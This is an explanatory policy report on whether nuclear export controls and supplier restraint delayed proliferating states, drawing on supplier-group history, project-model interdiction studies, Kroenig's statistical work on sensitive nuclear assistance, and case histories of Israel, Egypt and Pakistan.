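# Did Export Controls and Supplier Restraint Delay Nuclear and Missile Programs?

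## What suppliers withhold and what a weapons program needs

Nuclear export controls are government rules on who may sell nuclear material, equipment and know-how abroad, to whom, and on what conditions. Supplier states began coordinating these rules in the early 1970s, just after the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force, and in 1987 some of them added a similar arrangement for missiles. They hoped to prevent more states from getting nuclear weapons, or at least to delay them.

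Some states acquired nuclear weapons despite supplier controls. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted thirty-one countries that at least explored a weapons program, seventeen that launched one and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Six of the ten (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and, by most accounts, Israel) had them before any supplier group met. The other four (India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea) acquired them while controls were in place. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, leaving nine nuclear-armed states today. *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025), a Belfer Center task force report, notes that only North Korea has joined the group in the past twenty-five years.

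Suppliers refused all four of the later arrivals at some point, but all four carried on. Denial rarely stopped a determined government, and scholars disagree about whether it bought time and how much. R. Scott Kemp argues, as reported in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), that policymakers rely far too heavily on limiting access to sensitive technology and that the approach is failing. The question is topical again because the United States now restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly in the hope of buying time.

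Supply-side denial is the withholding of materials, equipment or know-how from a weapons program, whether by export control, supplier restraint or interdiction (the seizure of a shipment in transit). The Belfer Center task force also counts trade controls and measures against smuggling as denial, but it groups interdiction with air strikes and cyberattacks. This report includes interdiction because a seized shipment and a refused licence have much the same effect on a program waiting for a part. Delay is the difference between when a program reached a milestone and when it would have reached it without denial. It is hard to measure mainly because no archive records the second date.

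### What a first bomb requires

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material (the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium that explodes in a fission bomb), a working weapon design, and a way to deliver the weapon.

Enriching uranium is one of the two ways to get material for a bomb. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb, and 99.3 percent uranium-238, which is no use for this purpose. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3.5 to 5 percent, while weapons programs usually aim for about 90 percent. The work is slow and expensive because the two isotopes behave almost identically, so a plant has to separate them by a tiny difference in mass. The usual machine today is the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder, and a program needs a great many of them running together.

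The other way to get material for a weapon is to produce plutonium in a reactor. Some of the uranium fuel turns into plutonium as the reactor runs, and reprocessing chemically separates that plutonium from the used fuel. This separation is easier than enrichment, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), because plutonium and uranium are different elements and can be separated with well-known techniques. But the used fuel is so radioactive that the work must be done by remote control behind heavy shielding, and the state first needs a suitable reactor.

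The Union of Concerned Scientists calls the lack of weapon-usable material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, spent most of its money on the sites that produced this material. Of roughly $2 billion spent through 1945, 63 percent went to Oak Ridge, the site of the uranium plants, 21 percent to Hanford, which made plutonium, and 4 percent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed and built the bombs, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists costs that total about $1.58 billion for the two production sites and $74 million for Los Alamos, in dollars of the time.

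Those figures measure money, which is only a rough stand-in for time. They also somewhat overstate the burden of producing material compared with designing a weapon, because the Americans did not know which enrichment method would work and paid for several at once. Gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas seeps through porous barriers, took 27 percent of the total, and electromagnetic separation, which sorts isotopes with large magnets, took another 25 percent. A state that copies a proven method can avoid some of that spending. Even so, the gap is so wide that no plausible correction would make design cost more than material.

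Design work includes turning the material into metal parts and building the explosive system that sets the bomb off. A team can do much of it while the enrichment plant or reactor is still being built, so denial delays the program only if it lengthens the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks. Suppose the material takes ten years and the design four, and both start on the same day. A three-year delay at the enrichment plant would delay the whole program by three years, whereas the designers could lose three years and still finish three years before the material was ready.

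Getting the nuclear material is usually the slowest part of making a bomb, but Iran became an exception. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks meant that Iran would have needed at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that American intelligence also put the remaining weapon work at about a year and assumed that Iran could do both at once, so the total was about a year. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran built up a large stock of partly enriched uranium. By May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency thought that producing enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb would take "probably less than one week". Estimates for the weapon work had fallen much less. A State Department official still gave about a year in 2022, and General Mark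 Milley said "several months" in 2023. By then, withholding another centrifuge part would hardly have delayed a first bomb. It is unclear how far the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 and February 2026 changed either estimate.

Delivery systems seldom determine when a state gets its first nuclear weapon, because an aircraft can carry one. They matter more for how useful the weapon is afterwards. A bomb that fits on a missile has to be smaller and tougher than one that only has to explode at a test site, and the missile is itself a long engineering project with separate suppliers and export controls.

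### What the controls act on

Suppliers can withhold natural or enriched uranium, as well as non-nuclear materials such as the heavy water and very pure graphite that some reactors need. Withholding these materials hinders a state with its own uranium mines less than one without.

Complete plants are much more useful to a weapons program. A state that buys a reprocessing or enrichment plant gets years of engineering in one contract, and it can reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to make uranium for weapons instead of reactor fuel. Suppliers therefore treat these two kinds of plant as a separate category.

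A state that cannot buy a plant may try to buy what it needs to build one. Those purchases can include dual-use items, meaning equipment or material with both civilian and weapons uses. A precision machine tool that shapes aircraft parts can also shape centrifuge parts, and thousands of ordinary factories own one. Suppliers cannot restrict every dual-use item without severely damaging their own trade, so the official dual-use list covers only items that its drafters considered both "significant" and "controllable". They deliberately left out a good deal of useful equipment.

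Know-how is the hardest thing for suppliers to withhold. The supplier groups' rules cover blueprints and software, but much of what it takes to run a plant is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice rather than from drawings. Suppliers also deliberately provide a fair amount of training. The United States has civilian nuclear cooperation agreements covering forty-nine countries, which provide for exchanges of experts, among other things. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspection body in Vienna, also runs a large technical assistance program. The agency attaches special conditions to four sensitive areas of technology, but Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025) note in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* that these conditions do not cover all the equipment and knowledge that such assistance might pass on.

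### The supplier groups

The main rules grew out of Article III.2 of the NPT. It forbids parties to the treaty to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounts and inspections. The treaty did not define that equipment, so suppliers competing for the same customers needed to agree on a definition. The dates below for the nuclear groups follow the official documents in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

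| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1970 | The NPT enters into force. |
| 1971 | Fifteen supplier states start meeting in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on what Article III.2 covers. |
| 1974 | India tests a nuclear device. The Zangger Committee publishes its "trigger list" of items whose export triggers safeguards. |
| 1975 | Seven suppliers meet in London and form what becomes the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). |
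| 1978 | The NSG publishes its first guidelines, then falls inactive until 1991. |
| 1987 | A group of supplier states founds the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to coordinate missile export rules. |
| 1992 | The NSG adds rules for dual-use items and makes inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities a condition of supply. |
| 2004 | The NSG adopts a "catch-all" rule for unlisted items that may be meant for a weapons program. |

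India's nuclear test led suppliers to form the NSG alongside the Zangger Committee. The test showed that a state could turn technology it had received for peaceful purposes to other ends, and the suppliers wanted stricter terms than the NPT's. They also wanted to include France, a major exporter that had no place on the Zangger Committee because it had not joined the NPT. The NSG's 1978 guidelines went beyond the trigger list by asking members to show restraint in selling enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants, but a government could still decide to sell them.

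For its first decade and a half, the system had two large gaps. First, safeguards covered only the imported item, so a buyer could import a reactor, open it to inspectors, and run a second, uninspected plant nearby. The 1992 condition closed this gap for new sales, although the NSG exempted India in 2008. Second, the system did not cover dual-use equipment. Iraq was a party to the NPT, but much of its secret program consisted of buying unlisted industrial goods and using them to make the listed ones at home, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* recounts. The discovery of that program after the 1991 Gulf War prompted the suppliers to agree on a dual-use list the next year, with sixty-seven categories. Judging how much the NSG achieved before then requires looking at the record of programs that began after 1970.

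None of these nuclear rules is binding under international law. The NSG now has forty-eight members, but it has no secretariat and takes no joint decisions on licences. Each government writes the guidelines into its own law and judges each application itself. Since 1992, a member that refuses a dual-use sale tells the others, and they are supposed to consult it before approving the same sale. This is meant to stop a buyer refused by one member from simply buying from another. The NSG says almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programs outside safeguards.

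Many developing states regard the arrangement as unfair, and some call the NSG a "cartel" that infringes their right under the NPT to peaceful nuclear technology. Maletta and colleagues report that China, itself a member, has taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which adopted resolutions on it in 2021, 2022 and 2024 with growing support.

### Four possible effects of denial

People who defend export controls often group several effects together, though a control can produce one without the others. The Belfer Center task force says that denial makes the path to a weapon "slower and more costly". Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, writes that the traditional tools may slow a program, raise its financial or political cost, or stigmatize it.

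Denial may keep a program from ever starting if a government decides that building what it cannot import would be too expensive. By Bleek's figures, fourteen countries explored nuclear weapons and went no further, and controls may have helped to discourage some of them. But a decision not to start leaves little evidence of the reasons for it. Many of the countries that might have wanted a bomb were also American allies under American protection, and had a great deal to lose by seeking one.

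Supplier refusals can also end a program that has already started. Seven of Bleek's seventeen launched programs never produced a deliverable weapon. Export controls cannot be credited with all seven, since governments also drop such projects under diplomatic pressure, after a change of regime, or when the original threat goes away. Denial can work together with any of these by keeping a program unfinished until something else ends it. American negotiators reasoned similarly about Iran. Jon Wolfsthal, who served on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote in 2022 that the one-year margin was meant to leave time for an international response.

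A program may also succeed in building a bomb, but later than it would have without the supplier's refusal. This is delay in the strict sense, and most of the argument is about it. A missing component delays the whole program if it is on the critical path and the state can neither make it nor buy it elsewhere.

Finally, export controls may make a program more expensive without delaying it. A government can often avoid delay by paying middlemen a premium, setting up its own workshop for parts it would rather have imported, or funding two routes to fissile material in case one fails. The United States funded two routes in the 1940s simply because it was in a hurry. The extra cost may be a serious burden for a poor state and may mean fewer weapons later, but the controls have not delayed the program if the first bomb arrives on schedule.

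## How a delay is estimated

Pakistan first produced highly enriched uranium in 1983. A claim that export controls delayed this by three years implies that Pakistan would otherwise have done it in 1980. Researchers estimate this hypothetical date in three main ways.

Some studies use statistics to compare states' nuclear programs that had an advantage, such as foreign help, with those that lacked it. They often use hazard models, which estimate the chance that a program gets the bomb in any given year. They use one group's record to estimate how the other would have fared with or without the advantage. The comparison is fair only if the two groups are otherwise alike, which is rare among nuclear programs.

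Other researchers write a detailed history of one program. A historian can find out which part a supplier refused, what the engineers did while they waited, and what they used in the end. This evidence bears more directly on the question, but the historian still has to judge how fast the work would have gone if the engineers had had the part. Much of the testimony also comes from participants, who have their own reasons to exaggerate or minimize the obstacles.

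An analyst can instead build a project model by listing the engineering tasks in a weapons program, estimating how long each one takes, and calculating the finish date with and without the denial. This gives a precise answer, but both dates are now hypothetical.

### The arithmetic of a denied part

A weapons program can usually choose between technical routes, for example between two enrichment methods, or between uranium and plutonium. Each route has its own critical path, and a program that chooses well takes the route on which that path is shortest:

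finish time = the minimum, over all routes, of the longest chain of tasks on that route

A task off the critical path has slack, or time to spare, which is why the bomb designers in the earlier example could lose three years without delaying the program. But a delay longer than the slack still holds up the whole project. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) illustrates this with a small invented project. Interfering with any one task on its critical path delays the project by two weeks. Another task, off the critical path, has two weeks of slack, but interfering with it would delay it by six weeks and the project by four, which makes it the best target.

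The next-best route also limits the delay. Suppose route A normally takes eight years and denial adds five, while route B, which suppliers cannot block, takes nine. The delay then depends on when the program switches to route B.

| What the program does | Finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to route B at the start | 9 years | 1 year |
| Switches after 3 wasted years on route A | 3 + 9 = 12 years | 4 years |
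| Never switches | 8 + 5 = 13 years | 5 years |

If the program switches at once, even a total ban on route A delays it by only one year. Most of the possible delay comes from the time a program spends on a route that suppliers have already obstructed. By this arithmetic, suppliers delay a program more by keeping it waiting for a part that never comes than by clearly refusing on the first day. After four years lost on route A, switching no longer helps, because route B would also finish in year 13.

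The delay in the middle row is four years only if nothing from the first three years carries over to route B. If that work shortened route B by two years, the program would finish in year 10 and the delay would be two years. If suppliers can block both routes, adding five years to each, route A takes thirteen years and route B fourteen, so the program stays on route A and is delayed by the full five years.

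### Models of a first weapon

Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006) built the fullest published model of this kind in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*. It follows an imagined program from concentrated uranium ore to the final assembly of a first small batch of weapons. They estimated the time, labor, energy and money that each task would need, both at a normal pace and with extra resources to speed it up. Sagan (2010) reports in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* that the model's 196 tasks would take 338 weeks at a normal pace and 260 weeks, or five years, in a crash program. A state that already had a prototype enrichment plant would still need 216 weeks.

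Three years later the same team, Brown and colleagues, added an opponent, an "interdictor" who picks a few tasks to delay by embargo or other means short of force. The builder sees which tasks are delayed and replans to finish as early as possible, choosing among three enrichment methods and deciding which tasks to speed up. Delaying one task moved the finish from 260 weeks to 316. Delaying two moved it to 350 weeks, three to 352 and four to 368. The largest delay found was 108 weeks, or about two years. The computation did not prove that the plans for three and four tasks were the most damaging possible, and the true maximum delay for four could be as high as 126 weeks.

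Advance warning saved the builder surprisingly little time. In a separate comparison where two tasks were delayed, a builder that never noticed the interference finished in 356 weeks, while one that saw it and replanned finished in 348. Brown and colleagues conclude that the project has "real, unavoidable fragilities".

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the interdictor learns which enrichment method the builder has chosen in time to delay the tasks specific to it, so the builder can't avoid the delay by switching methods. In the model, the three methods take almost the same time when the builder hurries them, differing by only about four weeks. If suppliers could block only one method, a builder with enough money could switch to another and lose very little time. The model's two-year figure therefore applies only if suppliers can block all three.

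The length of each delay is also an assumption. The team assigned every task a fixed delay of between four months and five years, and assumed that interference always works. The model does not test whether a real embargo would hold up a purchase for that long. Every plan the computer selected includes one step in bringing the enrichment plant into operation. That step is an operation inside the plant, not a purchase, so it is hard to see how refusing an export licence would delay it. On the other hand, the interdictor must take all its actions before the project starts. An interdictor that could save some actions and respond to events would do at least as well, so in this respect the model understates what denial can achieve.

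The estimate is for a hypothetical medium-sized developing country with power reactors, good universities, a modern chemical industry and its own uranium. A poorer state might take far longer, with or without denial. Sagan objects that the task times come from American experience, which could bias them either way. They reflect American levels of competence, which would make the estimate too short for most new programs. But they also include the careful testing and safety work done for the Cold War arsenal, which a government in a hurry could skip. Sagan does not know which error is larger. The delay is the difference between the finish dates with and without denial. Both dates are calculated from the same task times, so some of the error may cancel, but a wrong time can also lead to the wrong task being identified as critical to the finish date.

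A later paper, *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, treats the length of the project as uncertain instead of using a fixed timetable. It describes how to find the interdiction plan that most increases the expected duration, whether that plan is set in advance or adapted as the work proceeds. This is closer to how governments act, but someone still has to supply the delay for each task.

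A baseline can also be drawn from the histories of real programs. Sagan reviews a 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, which gathered the histories of many enrichment and reprocessing programs. It gives an average of fourteen years to reach production with gas centrifuges, which eighteen countries had pursued and seven had made work. For electromagnetic separation the average is three years, but only one of the eleven interested countries succeeded. These averages mix rich industrial states with poor ones, and early programs with later ones that faced stricter controls. Using fourteen years as the time a centrifuge program takes without denial would therefore include some of the effect of denial in the baseline.

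### When a program starts and finishes

Measuring how long a program took requires a start date, and scholars often disagree about it. Governments usually decide in secret to start a program, and research with civilian uses may already have been under way for years. In *Explaining the Path and Pace of Nuclear Weapons Programs*, Koch (2014) compared her start dates for twenty-four states with those in a widely used 2007 dataset by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke. Eleven differed, including those for four states that the older dataset left out. Four of the other dates were one or two years apart, and those for Sweden and Yugoslavia were six years apart. For North Korea, Jo and Gartzke give 1982 and Koch gives 1968, which she calls a cautious best estimate. North Korea first tested a weapon in 2006, so its program took either twenty-four or thirty-eight years, a difference seven times the largest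 delay in the project model.

Even the number of programs is open to dispute. Koch counts twenty-four, while Bleek counts seventeen that were launched. Bleek compiled his list partly to show where scholars' dates differ and why.

The finish also needs a definition. Outside observers often say that Japan could build a nuclear weapon in six months to a year. According to Sagan, an internal Japanese government study reportedly estimated three to five years, because it assumed a warhead small enough for a missile and the plants to support it. Both estimates could be right, but a study that took its start from one and its finish from the other would produce a meaningless figure for the delay.

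Governments also speed up or slow down their programs between start and finish. Koch calls these changes "pace decisions" and separates them from the stage a program has reached, since their results may take years to appear. Her timeline for Pakistan shows both the pace decisions and the stages.

| Year | Decision about pace | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Start the weapons program | |
| 1975 | Speed up | |
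| 1977 | Speed up | |
| 1983 | | Highly enriched uranium; "cold" test of a device, without weapons-grade material |
| 1986 | | Weapon deliverable by aircraft |
| 1989 | Slow down | Weapon assumed to be deliverable by missile |
| 1998 | | Plutonium production; nuclear tests |
| 2007 | Speed up | |

Pakistan took eleven years to produce weapon material, fourteen to have a bomb that an aircraft could carry, and twenty-six to test one, so the estimated delay depends on the milestone used. By 1989 Pakistan's civilian and military leaders agreed that they had enough to deter an attack, and they may also have wanted to reassure the United States, which was pressing them to stop. A researcher who measured to the 1998 tests could easily attribute to supplier restraint nine years in which Pakistan chose not to test.

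The timeline also shows how uncertain such dates are. In an appendix to the same dissertation, Koch dates the first speed-up to June 1974 and attributes it to the prime minister's wish to get as far as possible before the restrictions that followed India's test took hold. If so, the prospect of denial made Pakistan hurry, and an estimate that counted only refused shipments would overstate the delay.

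Other governments reacted to a loss of supplies in opposite ways. Koch records that China began a crash program in 1960 after the Soviet Union withdrew its help. India, cut off by its suppliers after its 1974 test, had decided by 1976 to slow down. Sometimes the cause of a change in pace is entirely domestic. Across all the programs she studied, Koch finds that governments were less likely to speed up if they had weak civilian control over the military, and more likely to speed up if they had independent nuclear agencies.

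In the project model, the choice of pace matters as much as denial does. A crash program finishes 78 weeks sooner than a normal one, which is more than the delay from holding up one task but less than the delay from holding up two. Some governments do not hurry at all. Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, describes a five-decade pattern in which states acquire the technology to make weapon material and then put off building a weapon, or never build one.

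### Few cases and many causes

Statistical studies try to average out such differences, but they have few cases to work with. Koch's model of why states start weapons programs uses 3,258 observations, nearly all of them years in which a country did not start one. The result depends on at most two dozen decisions to start. When she removed either Israel or Pakistan, the apparent effect of facing a stronger conventional enemy was no longer statistically significant, even at the lenient 10 percent level she used. When she substituted Jo and Gartzke's start dates, the effect of having a nuclear rival narrowly missed the same threshold. Her model covers whether states start programs, not how long they take to finish, but studies of duration must rely on the same few programs, and even fewer of those produced a bomb.

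*North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018) notes that most theories of proliferation gave North Korea little chance of getting nuclear weapons because it was poor, ruled through personal patronage and under threat of attack. Its unexpected success shows how much a single case can matter, since there have been only ten successes in history and each is a tenth of the evidence.

Researchers also lack a clean comparison group of unaided programs. Sagan points out that every nuclear-armed state had some outside help, including the United States, which drew on scientists from Germany and allied countries. Suppliers keep the closest watch on the states they think most likely to build a bomb and refuse them more often, so a study could find that the programs refused most often were more likely to succeed, even if every refusal had slowed them down.

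Secrecy makes delays harder to estimate. Pakistan decided in 2007 to speed up its program, and American newspapers reported the effects two years later. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found Iraq much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated, so an outsider trying to measure the effect of export controls on Iraq in 1990 would have badly underestimated the program's progress.

Denial is also seldom the only influence on a program's schedule. *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* lists other means of preventing or delaying a weapons program: limited military strikes, cyberattacks, electronic warfare, assassinations and sabotage. Economic sanctions can drain the budget, and a war can either divert money from the program or make it more urgent. Allies may press a government to stop. Koch records that Iran's new revolutionary rulers all but closed the nuclear program in 1979 and that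 its scientists fled. Bad management can look much like denial from outside, since in both cases the plant does not work. Foreign help speeds a program up and may hide a real delay, because a program that lost three years to a supplier's refusal and gained three from a smuggler finishes on time.

A statistical study can adjust for some of these causes if it has dates for them, but there are too few programs to adjust for many at once. A case history can sometimes separate the causes by tracing a single component. If records show that engineers were idle because they lacked it, that no other task was holding them up, and that they had no alternative ready, the length of the wait is a fair estimate of the delay. Without such records, a historian can usually give only a range.

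## Does sensitive nuclear assistance speed acquisition?

Suppliers refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants because they expect such a plant to bring the buyer closer to a bomb. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) tested this by comparing how often states that received this kind of help between 1945 and 2000 acquired nuclear weapons with how often other states did.

He had four reasons to expect assistance to have an effect. A state with a proven design can skip inventing its own. Foreign experts bring tacit knowledge. Imports can be cheaper than building a nuclear industry from nothing, especially since some suppliers had strategic motives and charged little. And a program that moves fast gives its opponents less time to stop it. For example, by the time American intelligence understood how far Israel's program had advanced, Washington had few ways left to change Israel's mind.

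### The twelve recipients

Kroenig counted three kinds of aid from a capable supplier state as sensitive nuclear assistance: help designing and building nuclear weapons, a significant quantity of weapons-grade fissile material, and help building enrichment or reprocessing plants that could make such material, including the supply of key components. He excluded ordinary reactors, uranium mining, scientific exchanges, bombers and missiles. He included a case only if at least two sources confirmed it, and identified twelve recipients.

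| Recipient | First help | Supplier | Kind of help | First weapon by 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1958 | Soviet Union | Reprocessing, enrichment | 1964 |
| Israel | 1959 | France | Reprocessing, weapon design | 1967 |
| Japan | 1971 | France | Reprocessing | None |
| Pakistan | 1974 | France, China | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | 1990 |
| Taiwan | 1975 | France | Reprocessing | None |
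| Iraq | 1976 | Italy | Reprocessing | None |
| Brazil | 1979 | Germany | Reprocessing, enrichment | None |
| Egypt | 1980 | France | Reprocessing | None |
| Iran | 1984–1995 | China, Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | None |
| Algeria | 1986 | China | Reprocessing | None |
| Libya | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment, weapon design | None |
| North Korea | 1997 | Pakistan | Reprocessing, enrichment | None |

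Of the nine states that acquired weapons in the period, only China, Israel and Pakistan had received sensitive nuclear assistance, at least by this definition. The other six were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, India and South Africa. North Korea tested its first weapon six years after the data end.

### From a coefficient to a hazard ratio

Three successes among twelve recipients is a much better rate than six among all the other countries in the world, but most of those countries never wanted a bomb or could not have afforded one. Kroenig therefore used a Cox proportional hazards model, a common version of the hazard models described earlier. His data have one observation for each country in each year, 5,901 in all, for 156 countries. The model leaves open the underlying hazard (the yearly chance of getting the bomb) and estimates the factor by which each characteristic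 multiplies it. This factor is the hazard ratio:

hazard with help = hazard without help × exp(coefficient)

The coefficient for sensitive assistance is 2.093 in the full model, which controls for income per person, industrial capacity, long-running rivalries, alliances with nuclear powers, democracy and trade. A recipient's hazard of acquisition is therefore about eight times that of an otherwise similar state (exp(2.093) = 8.11).

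Kroenig then limited the comparison to the eighteen states that had weapons programs, which left 398 observations. This test is more relevant to delay because it no longer compares Pakistan with countries that were not seeking weapons. The coefficient falls to 1.478, and exp(1.478) = 4.38, an increase of 338 percent.

As a further check, Kroenig matched observations of recipients with observations of similar states that had received no such assistance. Before matching, 75 percent of recipient observations came from states above his threshold of industrial capacity, compared with 23 percent of the others, and 76 percent came from states in a lasting rivalry, compared with 27 percent. Matching removed nearly all of both gaps, and the estimated effect of assistance rose. Kroenig reports that assistance increased the hazard of acquisition by more than 1,200 percent, but his coefficient implies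 a hazard 12.8 times as high, an increase of 1,183 percent.

| Comparison | Coefficient | Hazard ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 156 countries, no controls | 3.323 | 27.7 | 4.3 to 179 |
| 156 countries, all controls | 2.093 | 8.11 | 2.3 to 28 |
| 18 states with weapons programs, all controls | 1.478 | 4.38 | 1.1 to 17 |
| Matched sample, 48 countries | 2.552 | 12.8 | 1.7 to 96 |

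The ranges in the last column, which follow from Kroenig's standard errors, are very wide. Among states with programs, the data are almost as consistent with an effect too small to notice as with one that multiplies the hazard seventeenfold. But all four comparisons point in the same direction, and none of the ranges includes a ratio of one, which would mean no effect.

Industrial capacity had a much larger estimated effect than sensitive nuclear assistance. States that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had a hazard of acquiring nuclear weapons about thirty-one times that of other states. Kroenig concluded that states' ability to build a bomb matters more than their desire for one. If he is right, much of that ability comes from industrial capacity that export controls hardly affect.

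### What the ratio means in years

Converting a hazard ratio into years saved requires the hazard without help, which Kroenig's model does not estimate. As an illustration, if unaided programs had a constant 2 percent chance per year of producing a weapon, half would succeed within about 35 years (0.693 ÷ 0.02). If the hazard were 4.38 times as high, the median wait would drop to about 8 years. The resulting saving of 27 years depends on the 2 percent figure, which is invented.

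| Assumed hazard without help | Median wait without help | Median wait with help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 69 years | 16 years | 53 years |
| 2% a year | 35 years | 8 years | 27 years |
| 10% a year | 7 years | 1.6 years | 5 years |

The bottom row also shows a problem with assuming a constant hazard. It implies a one-in-ten chance of finishing in the first year, which no real program has, since the crash program in the project model described earlier needed five years. A higher hazard can also mean either that recipients get the bomb sooner or that more of them ever get it. Data that stop in 2000 can't distinguish a program that would have succeeded in 2005 from one that would never have succeeded. Kroenig estimated rates of acquisition, and converting them into a delay requires further assumptions.

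### Three successes

A Cox model estimates the hazard ratio by comparing each state that gets the bomb, at the time it does, with all those that still have none. So although there are 5,901 observations, the result depends on nine acquisitions at most, and the full model uses nine variables to explain them. Statisticians often recommend about ten events (here, acquisitions) for each variable.

Kroenig's result held when he dropped China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time. When he dropped any two of them, the effect of assistance was no longer statistically significant. He points out in a note that this is hardly surprising, because only one recipient that succeeded remains. Still, anyone who doubts the role of foreign help in two of these three programs has reason to doubt the whole finding.

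The measure of help is also crude, because it records only whether a state has *ever* received any. Israel counts the same as Taiwan, which by Kroenig's account received little. Pakistan counts as a recipient from 1974 because of a French reprocessing plant, but France pulled out in 1978 before finishing it, and the help that did most for Pakistan's bomb came from China in the 1980s. Grouping cancelled deals with completed ones would normally make an effect look smaller than it is, so a finished plant may speed acquisition more than the estimates suggest.

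The list of recipients somewhat supports that idea. Five states (Japan, Taiwan, Iraq, Egypt and Algeria) got help with reprocessing alone, and none of them has built a weapon. The other seven got at least two kinds of help, and four of those now have weapons, including North Korea, which acquired them after 2000. But suppliers may well give more help to states that are already determined to get the bomb, so the amount of help could partly reflect that determination.

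In a companion article, *Exporting the Bomb* (2009, expanded into a book in 2010), Kroenig found that the supplier's strategic position best explains who gets help, and that economic motives explain little. States tend to help when they share an enemy with the recipient, when they are too weak relative to the recipient to lose much if it gets a bomb, and when they can withstand pressure from the superpowers. The shared enemy is a problem for his other study, because a state with a dangerous enemy has more reason to build a bomb even without help. Kroenig controlled for rivalry, but only by recording whether a state had at least one lasting rival, so he could not distinguish a mild rivalry from a threat to the state's survival.

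### Israel and Egypt

Kroenig's main illustration compares Israel with its enemy Egypt. In 1958 Israel's nuclear program consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built a plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona. It also gave Israel a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israelis watch French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive help from the 1960s on, but both refused. Egypt still has no nuclear weapons and only a rudimentary civilian program.

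The Israeli half of the comparison is strong. Israel started with one small research reactor and probably could not have built a bomb in nine years without the plant at Dimona. This may be the clearest case of foreign help speeding up a program, though nobody can say by how much. Under Kroenig's definition, the French reactor would not count as sensitive assistance by itself, even though the reprocessing plant would have had nothing to process without it.

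Egypt is a poor control case. Kroenig describes it as a state that never found a supplier, yet his list of recipients includes it, with French help on reprocessing from 1980. His statistics therefore count Egypt as a recipient that failed. Both descriptions can be true if they refer to different decades. The Soviet Union and China refused to help Egypt when it was interested in a bomb, and by the time French help came, it had made peace with Israel and was about to ratify the NPT. Its failure to build a weapon after 1980 is weak evidence about whether help works, and its earlier failure could have had causes other than the refusals.

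France sided with Israel because Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt was backing the rebels France was fighting in Algeria. Wellerstein (2012), in a review of *Exporting the Bomb*, finds that the French archives support Kroenig's account, in which an Israeli bomb would complicate Egypt's plans with little downside for France. This affects the comparison because Egypt's hostility gave Israel a motive to seek a bomb as well as a supplier. The United States had turned down Israel's requests for such help and, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, also tried to stop France from providing it. Israel was therefore a target of denial as well as a recipient of assistance, and it got its reprocessing plant despite opposition from the world's most advanced nuclear power.

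### "Stop Helping Me"

Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, argued in a 2013 book chapter, "Stop Helping Me", that foreign help often does a nuclear program no good and sometimes sets it back. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security*, his reasoning is that engineers who receive finished technology miss the chance to develop the tacit knowledge they will need later. His statistical evidence is that states that got the bomb without help took less time than states that had help.

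Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025) explains how help can backfire. A design relies on the kinds of materials, factories and engineers available where it was made, and a poorer country may have none of them. If the country cannot make the parts, it has to keep waiting for foreign ones. An imported design can also commit a program to a needlessly difficult machine. Montgomery's main example is the network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan himself said that Iran and Libya lacked the infrastructure, trained people and know-how. Because the customers all used similar parts, the network also helped Western intelligence agencies find their programs.

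Montgomery's most striking number is Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to develop its centrifuge, while other countries took an average of two to develop simpler machines of their own design. This is not really evidence about assistance, because Khan took the plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company, without permission, and Kroenig counts only what supplier states provide. It does show that a bad design can delay a program by years, however the program obtained it.

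North Korea is better evidence for Montgomery. It received centrifuge technology from Pakistan, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so the Pakistani help did not bring that test forward. If Kroenig's data were extended by a few years, North Korea would still count as a fourth recipient that succeeded, and would probably strengthen his result even though the help did not cause its success.

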